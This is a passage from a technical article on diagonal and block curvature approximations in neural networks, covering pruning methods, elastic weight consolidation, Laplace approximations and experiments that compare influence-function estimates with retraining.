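An influence method can use the block structure without reducing the matrix to a diagonal. *HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) cites the transformer results to justify inverting each layer's curvature separately. It then assumes that the columns of each layer's gradient matrix are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, so that one dense matrix can serve for every column. The transformer results give some support to dropping the off-diagonal blocks, but none to treating the remaining blocks as identical. The differences between blocks that help to explain Adam's success are evidence against treating them that way.

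## What pruning experiments and later work found about diagonal curvature

Researchers were using diagonal curvature nearly thirty years before Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks. They used it to train networks faster and to prune them by deleting weights the network can do without. Both uses often succeeded, but they require less information about the curvature matrix than influence functions do.

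### A backward pass for second derivatives

Yann Le Cun derived a fast way to estimate the Hessian's diagonal in his 1987 doctoral thesis. Becker and Le Cun used it to speed up training in *Improving the convergence of backpropagation learning with second order method* (1988). *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) outlines the calculation and applies it to pruning.

Take one training example with loss L. Unit i receives the total input aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ and produces the output xᵢ = σ(aᵢ), where σ is the activation function. Write cᵢ for the second derivative of L with respect to aᵢ. Since aᵢ is linear in the weights,

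∂²L/∂wᵢⱼ² = cᵢxⱼ².

So one number per unit is enough to get the second derivative for every weight. At the output layer, cᵢ follows directly from the loss. For earlier layers, the method works backwards:

cᵢ = σ′(aᵢ)² Σₗ wₗᵢ² cₗ + σ″(aᵢ) ∂L/∂xᵢ,

where l runs over the units that unit i feeds into. Averaging over the training set gives the estimated diagonal. The whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

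The backward step is itself an approximation. The exact formula sums over all pairs of units, Σₖ Σₗ wₖᵢwₗᵢ ∂²L/∂aₖ∂aₗ, and the method keeps only the terms with k = l. Suppose a linear hidden unit feeds the two logits of a softmax classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.5. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. The true curvature for the hidden unit is 0 if both outgoing weights are 1, because the unit then shifts the two logits equally, and 1 if the weights are 1 and −1. The method estimates 0.5 in both cases.

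Martens, Sutskever and Swersky (2012), in *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature*, point out that this makes the estimate biased unless the matrices of second derivatives between units are diagonal. They also argue that no exact method is likely to be as fast. They construct a function that takes about n² operations to evaluate, and show that a fast way to compute its exact Hessian diagonal would give a fast way to multiply two n × n matrices. An earlier theorem shows that no algorithm in a broad class can do this multiplication in a number of operations proportional to n².

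Much of the error comes from the output layer. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues, 2024) compared several estimates with the exact diagonal on small digit classifiers with tanh units, using 40 random initialisations. Its method, HesScale, differs from Becker and Le Cun's only in starting the backward pass from the exact values p(1 − p) at the softmax layer. HesScale was much more accurate than the original method, and more accurate than every other estimate tested, including random estimates averaged over 50 samples.

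They attribute this accuracy to the matrices of second derivatives between units in the same layer, which they found to be close to diagonal. In a network with four hidden layers, the diagonal accounted for 79% to 88% of each matrix's sum of squared entries before training. After training, the share ranged from 96% in the last hidden layer down to 29% in the second, so describing all four matrices as diagonally dominant overstates the result. These matrices contain derivatives with respect to each unit's total input. The Hessian of the weights also contains the products xⱼxₗ of a layer's inputs, which can be strongly correlated even if the units' curvatures are independent.

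### A diagonal Gauss-Newton estimate

The term with σ″ can make the estimate negative. For a tanh output unit with a total input of 1, a target of −1 and squared error as the loss, the output is 0.76 and the two parts of cᵢ are 0.35 and −2.25, which sum to −1.90. An optimiser that divided the gradient by this number would step uphill, and a pruning method would predict that deleting the unit's weights lowers the error.

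Le Cun and colleagues note that the σ″ terms can sometimes be dropped, both at the output and in the backward step. The remaining factors are all squares or non-negative numbers, so no estimate can be negative. They call this the Levenberg-Marquardt approximation. Today we would say it estimates the diagonal of the GGN, with additional error from ignoring the cross terms between pairs of units.

Le Cun and colleagues do not mention Fisher information, though some later authors would call the result a diagonal Fisher. The estimate differs from the average squared gradient, which is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Martens credits Heskes (2000) with showing that the Fisher and the classical Gauss-Newton matrix are equivalent for squared error, and with proposing the Fisher as a more general substitute for the Hessian.

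### Optimal Brain Damage

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. If δ is the change in the weights and g is the gradient, the training error E changes by

ΔE = gᵀδ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms.

Le Cun and colleagues keep only the second term, which requires three assumptions:

- **Extremal:** training has reached a local minimum, so the gradient is zero.
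- **Diagonal:** deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of their separate effects, so the terms with i ≠ j drop out.
- **Quadratic:** the higher-order terms are negligible.

Deleting weight k means δₖ = −wₖ, so its predicted cost, or saliency, is

sₖ = hₖₖwₖ²/2.

The procedure is to train the network, delete the weights with the lowest saliency, retrain and repeat. This keeps a small weight if the loss curves steeply along it.

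When only one weight changes, every cross term is zero, whatever the Hessian. The diagonal assumption therefore matters only when several weights are deleted at once. With the two-parameter Hessian from the previous section, which has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it, if both weights are 1, each has a saliency of 0.5. The diagonal approximation predicts that deleting both raises the error by 1, but the increase is 1.9. If the weights are 1 and −1, the saliencies are the same, but deleting both raises the error by only 0.1.

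The experiment used a network that read handwritten and printed digits, trained on about 9,300 examples. Its 2,578 free parameters controlled some 100,000 connections, an average of about 39 each. The formula for a shared parameter sums the second derivatives for its connections and omits the cross terms between them, so even a single parameter's saliency involves some diagonal approximation in this network. Deleting the least salient parameters first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest first. Random deletion raised the error so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot.

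The sum of the saliencies predicted the increase in training error well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the predicted and actual increases diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attribute this to the off-diagonal terms, which matter more as the number of deletions grows, and the higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted. With retraining, performance on both training and test data stayed almost the same up to about 1,500 deletions. The 1,500 figure is weaker evidence for the diagonal approximation, because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for poorly chosen deletions.

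They also used charts of saliency to decide what to remove by hand from an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. They removed its second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data but only by 50% on the test data, and the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, allow the other weights to adjust when one is deleted. They look for the change δ that minimises ½δᵀHδ while taking weight q to zero. The solution, by Lagrange multipliers, is

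δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q, with cost w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where e_q has a 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. If H is diagonal, the cost reduces to the *Optimal Brain Damage* saliency. Otherwise it's lower, because correlated weights can take over some of the deleted weight's work. The ratio of the two costs is 1 − R², where R² is the share of variance from the regression result in the previous section.

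The two rules can choose different weights. Suppose three weights are 1, 1 and 0.8, each with a curvature of 1. The off-diagonal entry between the first two is 0.9, and the third is independent of both.

| Weight | Value | Cost with the others fixed | Cost after the others adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The diagonal rule deletes the third weight. Retraining can't repair the damage, because no other weight has the same function. The full inverse shows that it's better to delete the first weight and raise the second to 1.9.

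To get the inverse, Hassibi and Stork drop the part of the Hessian that contains the output errors, which leaves the GGN. For a network with one output this is the average of XXᵀ over P training examples, where X is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. They start from a small multiple of the identity, αI, and add one example at a time. Each addition changes the matrix by a rank-one term, so a standard identity updates the inverse directly:

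H⁻¹ ← H⁻¹ − H⁻¹XXᵀH⁻¹ / (P + XᵀH⁻¹X).

One pass through the data takes on the order of Pn² operations for n weights. The constant α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, acts as damping.

*Optimal Brain Surgeon* compared three pruning methods on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, with zero training error. Magnitude pruning, *Optimal Brain Damage* and *Optimal Brain Surgeon* each deleted a different weight. After either of the first two deletions, retraining could not get the network to compute XOR again. After the third, the formula's adjustment to the other weights brought the error back to zero without retraining. With other initial weights, the two simpler methods sometimes deleted the right weight, but only the method using the full inverse Hessian did so every time.

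This is a clean but very small test of the diagonal approximation. With zero training error, the residual term vanishes and the GGN equals the Hessian, so substituting one for the other can't explain the wrong choice. Both second-order methods also ignore higher-order terms, so the main remaining difference between them is whether they include the off-diagonal entries.

The larger experiments show that the full method works, but they do not isolate the effect of those entries because they do not compare it with *Optimal Brain Damage*. On the three MONK's problems, a set of logic-based classification benchmarks, the full method matched the accuracy of networks trained with weight decay while using 14, 15 and 4 weights instead of 58, 39 and 39. It also cut a text-to-speech network from 5,546 weights to 1,560 and lowered its test error.

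Hassibi and Stork report that the Hessian was "strongly non-diagonal" in every problem they examined, with many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. In a follow-up paper, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) found that pruning with the full inverse Hessian compared favourably with the diagonal pruning of *Optimal Brain Damage* on noisy classification problems. When they had already stopped training at the lowest validation error, pruning with the full inverse reduced the test error further, whereas diagonal pruning did not. They suspect that the retraining *Optimal Brain Damage* needs may cause the network to fit noise again.

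### How both pruning results can be right

The diagonal approximation predicted how much deleting 800 weights would increase one network's error, but pruning with it removed the wrong weight from a network with only nine weights. These findings are compatible because the sum of the saliencies can be accurate even if the Hessian is far from diagonal.

The cross term between two weights is at most twice the square root of the product of their saliencies in magnitude, so deleting weights with tiny saliencies involves only tiny cross terms, but many of them. For 800 weights of equal saliency, the true increase in error could be anything from zero to 800 times the predicted increase. Since the prediction was about right, the positive and negative cross terms must have largely cancelled. Cancellation across a large group of nearly useless weights does not show that the individual off-diagonal entries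 are small.

The digit network also had hundreds of expendable weights, so it hardly mattered which of them was deleted first. The XOR network had almost none, so deleting one wrong weight made it fail. In addition, the saliency sum estimates the increase in error with the other weights held fixed, which depends on H, whereas Hassibi and Stork's estimate depends on H⁻¹. When R² is 0.81, as for the two correlated weights, a diagonal approximation gets the first estimate right for a single deletion but overstates the second by a factor of more than five.

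Later pruning methods have continued both approaches. Fisher pruning uses the diagonal of the empirical Fisher in the saliency formula. WoodFisher, which Singh and Alistarh introduced in 2020, builds an inverse with the same kind of recursion as Hassibi and Stork, but from gradients of the loss at the training labels instead of gradients of the outputs. It therefore includes off-diagonal entries, but its matrix can weight the examples wrongly, as in the logistic regression case above. A method can thus improve on *Optimal Brain Damage* by including off-diagonal entries and still use a worse substitute for the Hessian.

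### Diagonal step sizes

Le Cun and his collaborators also used diagonal curvature to set a separate learning rate for each weight, in work from the late 1980s to 1998. The update is

wⱼ ← wⱼ − α gⱼ/(hⱼⱼ + λ),

where α is an overall learning rate and λ prevents very large steps where the curvature is low. Martens notes that people sometimes credit this idea to AdaGrad, an optimiser from 2011, when it is much older. AdaGrad and Adam use squared gradients in place of hⱼⱼ, and usually take the square root before dividing.

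Martens shows what can go wrong with squared gradients using the loss ½θ², which has its minimum at zero. The gradient is θ and the empirical Fisher is θ², so dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher gives a step proportional to 1/θ, which grows as θ approaches the minimum. The true Fisher is 1, and dividing by it gives a step straight to the minimum. In practice, taking the square root of the empirical Fisher and shrinking the learning rate reduce the problem.

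A more accurate diagonal seems to help an optimiser. Elsayed and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and averaged each result over 30 runs. Optimisers that used their improved diagonal did best on both networks, while one that used Becker and Le Cun's original estimate did so poorly that its curve fell below the plotted range. These results are evidence that the quality of the diagonal entries matters, but they don't show whether the off-diagonal entries matter.

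### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns a second task after a first one often loses its ability to do the first. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation to prevent this. While training on task B, they add a penalty for moving away from the parameters θ* learned on task A:

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θ*ⱼ)².

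Fⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the Fisher for task A, so the penalty holds important weights in place more firmly than unimportant ones. The penalty comes from the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior over parameters given task A's data as a Gaussian centred on θ*. The Fisher serves as the Gaussian's inverse covariance matrix.

The researchers tested the Fisher-weighted penalty on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing every weight equally protected the first task but restricted the network too much for it to learn the second. With the Fisher-weighted penalty, the network learned new tasks and retained the old ones. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent trained with the penalty learned to play several games, whereas one trained without it never achieved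 a total score better than one game's worth. The agent with the penalty still performed worse than ten separately trained networks.

To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. The agent tolerated noise better when the amount added to each weight was inversely proportional to its Fisher entry than when all weights received the same amount, so the diagonal had identified weights that mattered. But adding noise only to weights that, according to the Fisher, had no effect did as much damage as the inverse-Fisher noise. The team concluded that the method was "over-confident" about which weights were unimportant.

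Dropping the off-diagonal entries may not have caused that failure. A matrix with no negative eigenvalues can have a zero on its diagonal only if the rest of that row and column is zero, so dropping the off-diagonal entries can't give an important weight exactly zero importance. The more likely causes are that the Fisher describes only very small changes and that a limited sample of game states missed some of the weights' effects. For entries that are small but not zero, the diagonal approximation could also have contributed, since many small correlated effects can add up to a large one.

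Some of these penalties use the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes the diagonal as the usual practice in elastic weight consolidation, but its formula takes the labels from the data, so what it calls the Fisher is the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher gives very little weight to examples the model confidently gets right, so the penalty may be weakest for what the network has learned best.

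### A diagonal against a rank-one matrix

In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the diagonal penalty with one that uses off-diagonal entries. They worked with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When the input is mostly noise, the gradients for different training examples point in nearly the same direction or its opposite. The empirical Fisher is then close to cμμᵀ, where μ is the average gradient and c is a number. Storing μ takes no more memory than storing the diagonal.

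They measured this on a digit model small enough to hold the whole matrix in memory, using 1,024 examples at each of nine noise levels. The largest eigenvalue was usually ten to a hundred times the next one. The relative error of the diagonal approximation, in Frobenius norm, was close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. The error is this large because the diagonal holds so few of the matrix's entries. If μ has 10,000 entries of equal size, the diagonal of μμᵀ accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the sum of the squared entries.

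They then trained larger models to generate images of a few classes at a time. They measured forgetting as the average increase in FID (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) between learning a task and the end of training. Some of the models also used distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the previous one on generated images from earlier tasks.

| Forgetting (lower is better) | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
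|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 2.3 | 16.6 | 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal penalty | 5.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-one penalty | 0.6 | 7.4 | 15.2 |
| Diagonal penalty only | 51.1 | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| Rank-one penalty only | 58.3 | 77.4 | 41.3 |

With distillation, the rank-one penalty did better than the diagonal penalty on every dataset, and on the digits the diagonal penalty was worse than no penalty. Without distillation, the diagonal penalty led to slightly less forgetting, though the rank-one penalty often produced better images overall. Wang, Gupta and colleagues explain that neither penalty can work well alone if the tasks have no good solution in common. They averaged each result over only three runs and reported a single penalty strength of 15,000. Tuning the strength separately for each matrix might narrow the gap.

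A rank-one matrix would be a poor choice for influence, even where it is much closer to the Fisher than the diagonal is, because influence depends most on the directions of lowest curvature. The matrix has zero curvature in every direction except μ, so after damping, its inverse scales all the other directions equally. The influence score would then be the plain gradient product divided by the damping constant, with a correction along μ. A rank-one matrix can capture the directions of highest curvature, which matter most for a penalty.

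### Last-layer Laplace approximations

Elastic weight consolidation uses the Laplace approximation without inverting anything. When researchers use it to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, they do need the inverse, which makes that application a closer relative of influence. For logistic regression on frozen features, the variance of a test example's logit is

fᵀH⁻¹f/n,

where H is the Hessian of the average loss, including any penalty. This has the same form as an example's influence on itself, without the output errors.

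The final layer is often small enough to compare the diagonal, Kronecker-factored and full matrices directly. With a single logit, the Kronecker-factored matrix is the average of p(1 − p) multiplied by the average of ffᵀ. It keeps the correlations between features, which the diagonal drops, but ignores any relationship between the features and the model's confidence.

That relationship can matter as much as the correlations. In the earlier example, two features are each +1 or −1, all combinations are equally common, and both features have a trained weight of 2. The average of ffᵀ is the identity matrix, so the Kronecker and diagonal approximations are the same here.

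| Test features | Full fᵀH⁻¹f | Kronecker or diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 113 | 14.9 |
| (1, −1) | 8 | 14.9 |

The full matrix gives the first prediction's logit 14 times the variance of the second's, because the model is already confident on examples with matching features, so those examples do little to constrain the weights. Both approximations give the two logits the same variance. Even if a Kronecker-factored matrix performs no better than a diagonal one at the final layer, the off-diagonal entries may still matter, and only a comparison with the full matrix can show whether they do.

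### From single weights to influence

These applications use different parts of the curvature matrix, so a diagonal can be exact for one and badly wrong for another.

| Task | Quantity needed | Effect of keeping only the diagonal of H |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one weight, others fixed | Hₖₖ | None |
| Delete many weights, or penalise moving them | δᵀHδ | Omits cross terms, which may cancel |
| Delete one weight, others adjust | [H⁻¹]ₖₖ | Overstates the cost by a factor of 1/(1 − R²) |
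| Estimate influence | g_testᵀH⁻¹g_train | Can change the size, order and sign of scores |

For the digit network with 2,578 parameters, the first task needs one entry of the Hessian per weight. An influence score combines all 6.6 million entries of the inverse, because a training example's gradient usually involves many weights. The products g_test,ᵢ g_train,ⱼ that multiply those entries can have either sign, but the terms omitted by the diagonal approximation may not cancel.

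In the two-parameter Hessian with 0.9 off the diagonal, deleting a weight w raises the loss by 0.5w² if the other weight stays fixed and by 0.095w² if it adjusts. These factors are the same for both weights, so the diagonal always ranks them correctly for pruning. Yet, as the previous section showed, influence estimates that use the same diagonal can make a harmful training example look helpful.

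## Retraining experiments that compare exact and approximate curvature

An influence score can differ from the result of retraining because the curvature matrix is inaccurate, or because the formula's assumptions fail even with the exact Hessian. To tell these causes apart, researchers must invert the exact Hessian and retrain many models, so the most informative experiments use very small networks. The earliest tests compared influence scores with retraining but did little to separate the two causes.

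### Koh and Liang's tests

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on a model that meets its assumptions, their ten-class digit classifier with an L2 penalty. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest influence on its loss, and retrained the model with each of them removed, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones when they solved for H⁻¹g_test with conjugate gradients. LiSSA was also accurate when they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each. Each step used a single training image, so the ten runs together drew fewer images than the training set contains. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

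They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters and tanh units, trained on a tenth of the digits. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They computed influence with damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps without that image. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

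That result is encouraging, but the test was easy. It used the 100 images with the largest predicted effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise. Retraining also started from the trained weights, which avoids the variation from a new random initialisation.

Another of their tests shows what happens when the curvature is badly wrong. A linear support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how clearly the model classifies an example correctly. The second derivative of this loss is zero except at s = 1, where it doesn't exist. Koh and Liang set it to zero there too, which left only the penalty's curvature, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing an example. They then kept the trained weights but replaced the hinge in the influence calculation with a smooth approximation,

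t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)).

The predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original hinge loss at t = 0.001, and 0.91 at t = 0.1. The model and the retraining were the same in every case, so the improvement came entirely from the derivatives in the formula.

### The dispute over depth

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested more networks and often found much weaker agreement. They started with the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers, and used networks small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. With weight decay, an L2 penalty on the weights, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation was 0.51 after they added damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the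 correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably.

LiSSA did only slightly worse than the exact inverse in these networks, although the difference grew with depth. Most of the disagreement with retraining therefore remained even with the exact inverse.

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 40 most influential training images and continued training from the existing weights. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

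| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Deeper networks generally did worse. Weight decay greatly raised the correlation for LeNet on CIFAR-10 but lowered it for VGG13 and ResNet-18, perhaps because every network used the same penalty strength. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it fell sharply when the removed training images were ones with low predicted influence instead of the top 100.

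On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But training the original model for two more epochs, without removing any images, lowered the loss on one of those test images by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They suggest that the earlier result came from too few repetitions. However, they calculated influence from the last layer's gradients and retrained only that layer after removing each flower. With the lower layers frozen, the retraining problem is convex at any depth, so depth should have little effect. Their result supports using last-layer influence to predict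 the effect of retraining the last layer, but it does not refute the earlier finding about whole networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that accuracy dropped sharply as networks grew.

Their criticisms of the test itself are stronger. They show two models that both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, although the predicted changes follow the actual ones closely in one model and deviate widely in the other. They also found that the test loss jumped around when they continued training an MNIST network from its existing weights, which suggests that the network left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found that this kind of retraining and training from scratch gave similar correlations.

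### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues split the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

| Source | Cause | Can a more accurate inverse fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training from scratch can reach a different minimum from continuing at θ̂ | No |
| Proximity gap | Damping penalises movement away from θ̂ | No, though it may allow less damping |
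| Non-convergence gap | Retraining also continues the unfinished training | No |
| Linearisation error | The parameters do not move in a straight line as the example's weight changes | No |
| Solver error | The inverse is only approximate | Yes |

To measure these parts, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the networks' outputs on the training set after each change to the retraining problem. All five parts were small for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. For neural networks, the first three dominated, and the last two were at least ten times smaller in most cases. The non-convergence gap was the largest part in a two-layer transformer language model.

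On MNIST, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results depended heavily on the retraining method. For a network with two hidden layers, the Spearman correlation was 0.01 with training from scratch, 0.35 with continued training, and 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function, the modified retraining problem that leaves out the first three gaps. For ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining from scratch, and that they are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples.

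These results show that better curvature could do little to improve agreement with a single retraining run. But they can't show how much accuracy is lost by replacing the Hessian with the GGN, because the GGN is the correct matrix for the proximal Bregman response function. That function's penalty for departing from the trained network's predictions has zero slope with respect to the outputs at θ̂, so the residual term vanishes and the Hessian of the new objective is exactly G + λI. Measured against this function, an estimate that used the original Hessian would be less accurate, even if it predicted actual retraining better.

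Bae and colleagues found that increasing the damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap. A better solver can therefore help indirectly, by making it practical to use less damping.

### Noise in retraining

Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in the retraining runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", and show that common attribution methods can predict the distribution of outputs well even when they can't predict individual runs.

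Measuring the effect of removing one example can take many training runs. Suppose the removal changes the average test loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between random seeds. For the measured change to be twice its standard error, an experimenter needs about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The LDS needs fewer runs, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that it measures changes in the average output, so it misses examples that mainly affect how much the output varies between runs.

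They also give an argument for using the exact Hessian that does not require a convex loss. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every training step. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change as the example's weight falls. For gradient descent with learning rate η,

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)rₜ + ηg_train,

where H and g_train are the Hessian and the example's gradient at step t. If they stay fixed, this adds up the same kind of series as LiSSA and converges to H⁻¹g_train. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version for stochastic gradient descent. Its main conditions are that the learning rate decays suitably, the parameters settle at a local minimum, and the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions there. The limit is then the influence formula with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the non-zero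 eigenvalues of the Hessian, plus a component along the flat directions that depends on the path training took. For generalised linear models, such as a softmax layer on frozen features, that extra component is zero.

On a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat-direction component hardly affected the predictions.

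However, real training runs stop before this limit. As with LiSSA, stopping early matters most in directions of low curvature, where the exact inverse overstates how far removing an example would move the parameters. Some damping can therefore make influence scores more accurate for a model with limited training, even though it makes the inverse less accurate.

### Measuring each approximation separately

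Hong and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effects of different curvature approximations. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and measured influence on 179 test images. The networks used tanh hidden units, so the residual term was not automatically zero within each layer's block. To measure the effect of retraining, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models with different seeds on each half, for a total of 5,000 retrained models per setting.

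They computed the influence scores with five matrices, each adding one approximation to the one before:

1. the exact Hessian
2. the GGN, which equals the Fisher for this loss
3. the block-diagonal GGN, without curvature between layers
4. EK-FAC
5. K-FAC

The experiments used a pseudo-inverse instead of damping. It ignored eigenvalues of magnitude 0.0001 or less but kept the exact Hessian's negative eigenvalues of larger magnitude.

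Besides the LDS, they measured the error of each approximate inverse Ĥ⁻¹ on the training gradients v. They multiplied v by Ĥ⁻¹ and then by the exact Hessian, which should give v back, and averaged

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖².

More accurate matrices generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian did best or about as well as the GGN, and the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC followed in that order. The tables below show what percentage of the total difference between the exact Hessian and K-FAC comes from each step. The first is for networks with eight hidden layers of 16 units.

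| Step | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

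The negative figure means that EK-FAC scored slightly better than the block-diagonal GGN at 10 epochs. Hong and colleagues describe the drop of 71.6 as percentage points, but their LDS figures for each setting add up to 100, so these figures are shares of the total loss. The total also changes, and because the methods' scores were closer together near convergence, 47% of the loss at 1,000 epochs may be a small amount.

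After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN caused 3.5% of the matrix error but about 72% of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, it caused 0.04% of the matrix error and 5% of the LDS loss. This fits the theory, since the residual term shrinks as the network's output errors shrink. Hong and colleagues measured the residual and found that it became a much smaller part of the Hessian during training.

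At 10 epochs, the exact Hessian predicted retraining better than the GGN did, even though the network was far from a minimum. This is evidence against the argument that the GGN is the better choice when training stops early. But the evidence comes from a single small architecture, and Hong and colleagues say their uncertainty intervals were still considerable early in training. They also did not test whether damping or a different eigenvalue threshold would change the comparison.

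The way matrix error is measured helps explain why a small error can do so much damage. Suppose an approximation doubles the curvature in two directions, from 1 to 2 in one and from 0.001 to 0.002 in the other. If v has equal components along both, the two mistakes add equally to the matrix error, but the first changes the inverse by 0.5 and the second by 500. Influence scores can therefore depend heavily on mistakes that contribute little to the measured error.

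### The effects of depth and width

The second table is for networks with 16 units per hidden layer after 100 epochs of training. Its figures for eight layers are the same as those in the 100-epoch columns above.

| Step | Matrix error, 1 layer | LDS loss, 1 layer | Matrix error, 4 layers | LDS loss, 4 layers | Matrix error, 8 layers | LDS loss, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 39.7 | 2.6 | 19.4 |
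| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 6.6 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 25.0 | 12.6 | 26.3 |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 28.5 | 33.8 | 38.6 | 11.7 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 64.8 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 23.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 |

Every method had a lower LDS and a higher matrix error in deeper networks. In the network with one hidden layer, the two steps that approximate each layer's block caused 79% of the LDS loss. With four or eight layers, the GGN and block-diagonal steps mattered more. As Hong and colleagues added layers, curvature between layers made up a growing part of the GGN, and the residual term grew. The axes that K-FAC and EK-FAC share also became less similar to each block's true eigenvectors.

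Width had a smaller effect on the results. In networks with one hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 units, dropping the curvature between layers caused 47%, 25% and 43% of the LDS loss, respectively. Treating layers separately can therefore reduce accuracy even in a shallow network.

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the matrix error and most of the loss of influence accuracy. Their tables support the claim about matrix error better than the claim about influence accuracy. Across eight distinct settings, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused more than half the matrix error in five, but it never caused half the drop in LDS. The two steps within each layer's block together caused more than half the drop in LDS in only three settings. Which approximation does the most harm depends on the network's depth and how long it has trained.

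Hong and colleagues did not test an entry-wise diagonal, so their experiment does not show how much accuracy that approximation loses. They also did not test last-layer influence, convolutional networks or transformers. They chose small fully connected networks because retraining takes so much computation.

### A more accurate inverse in larger networks

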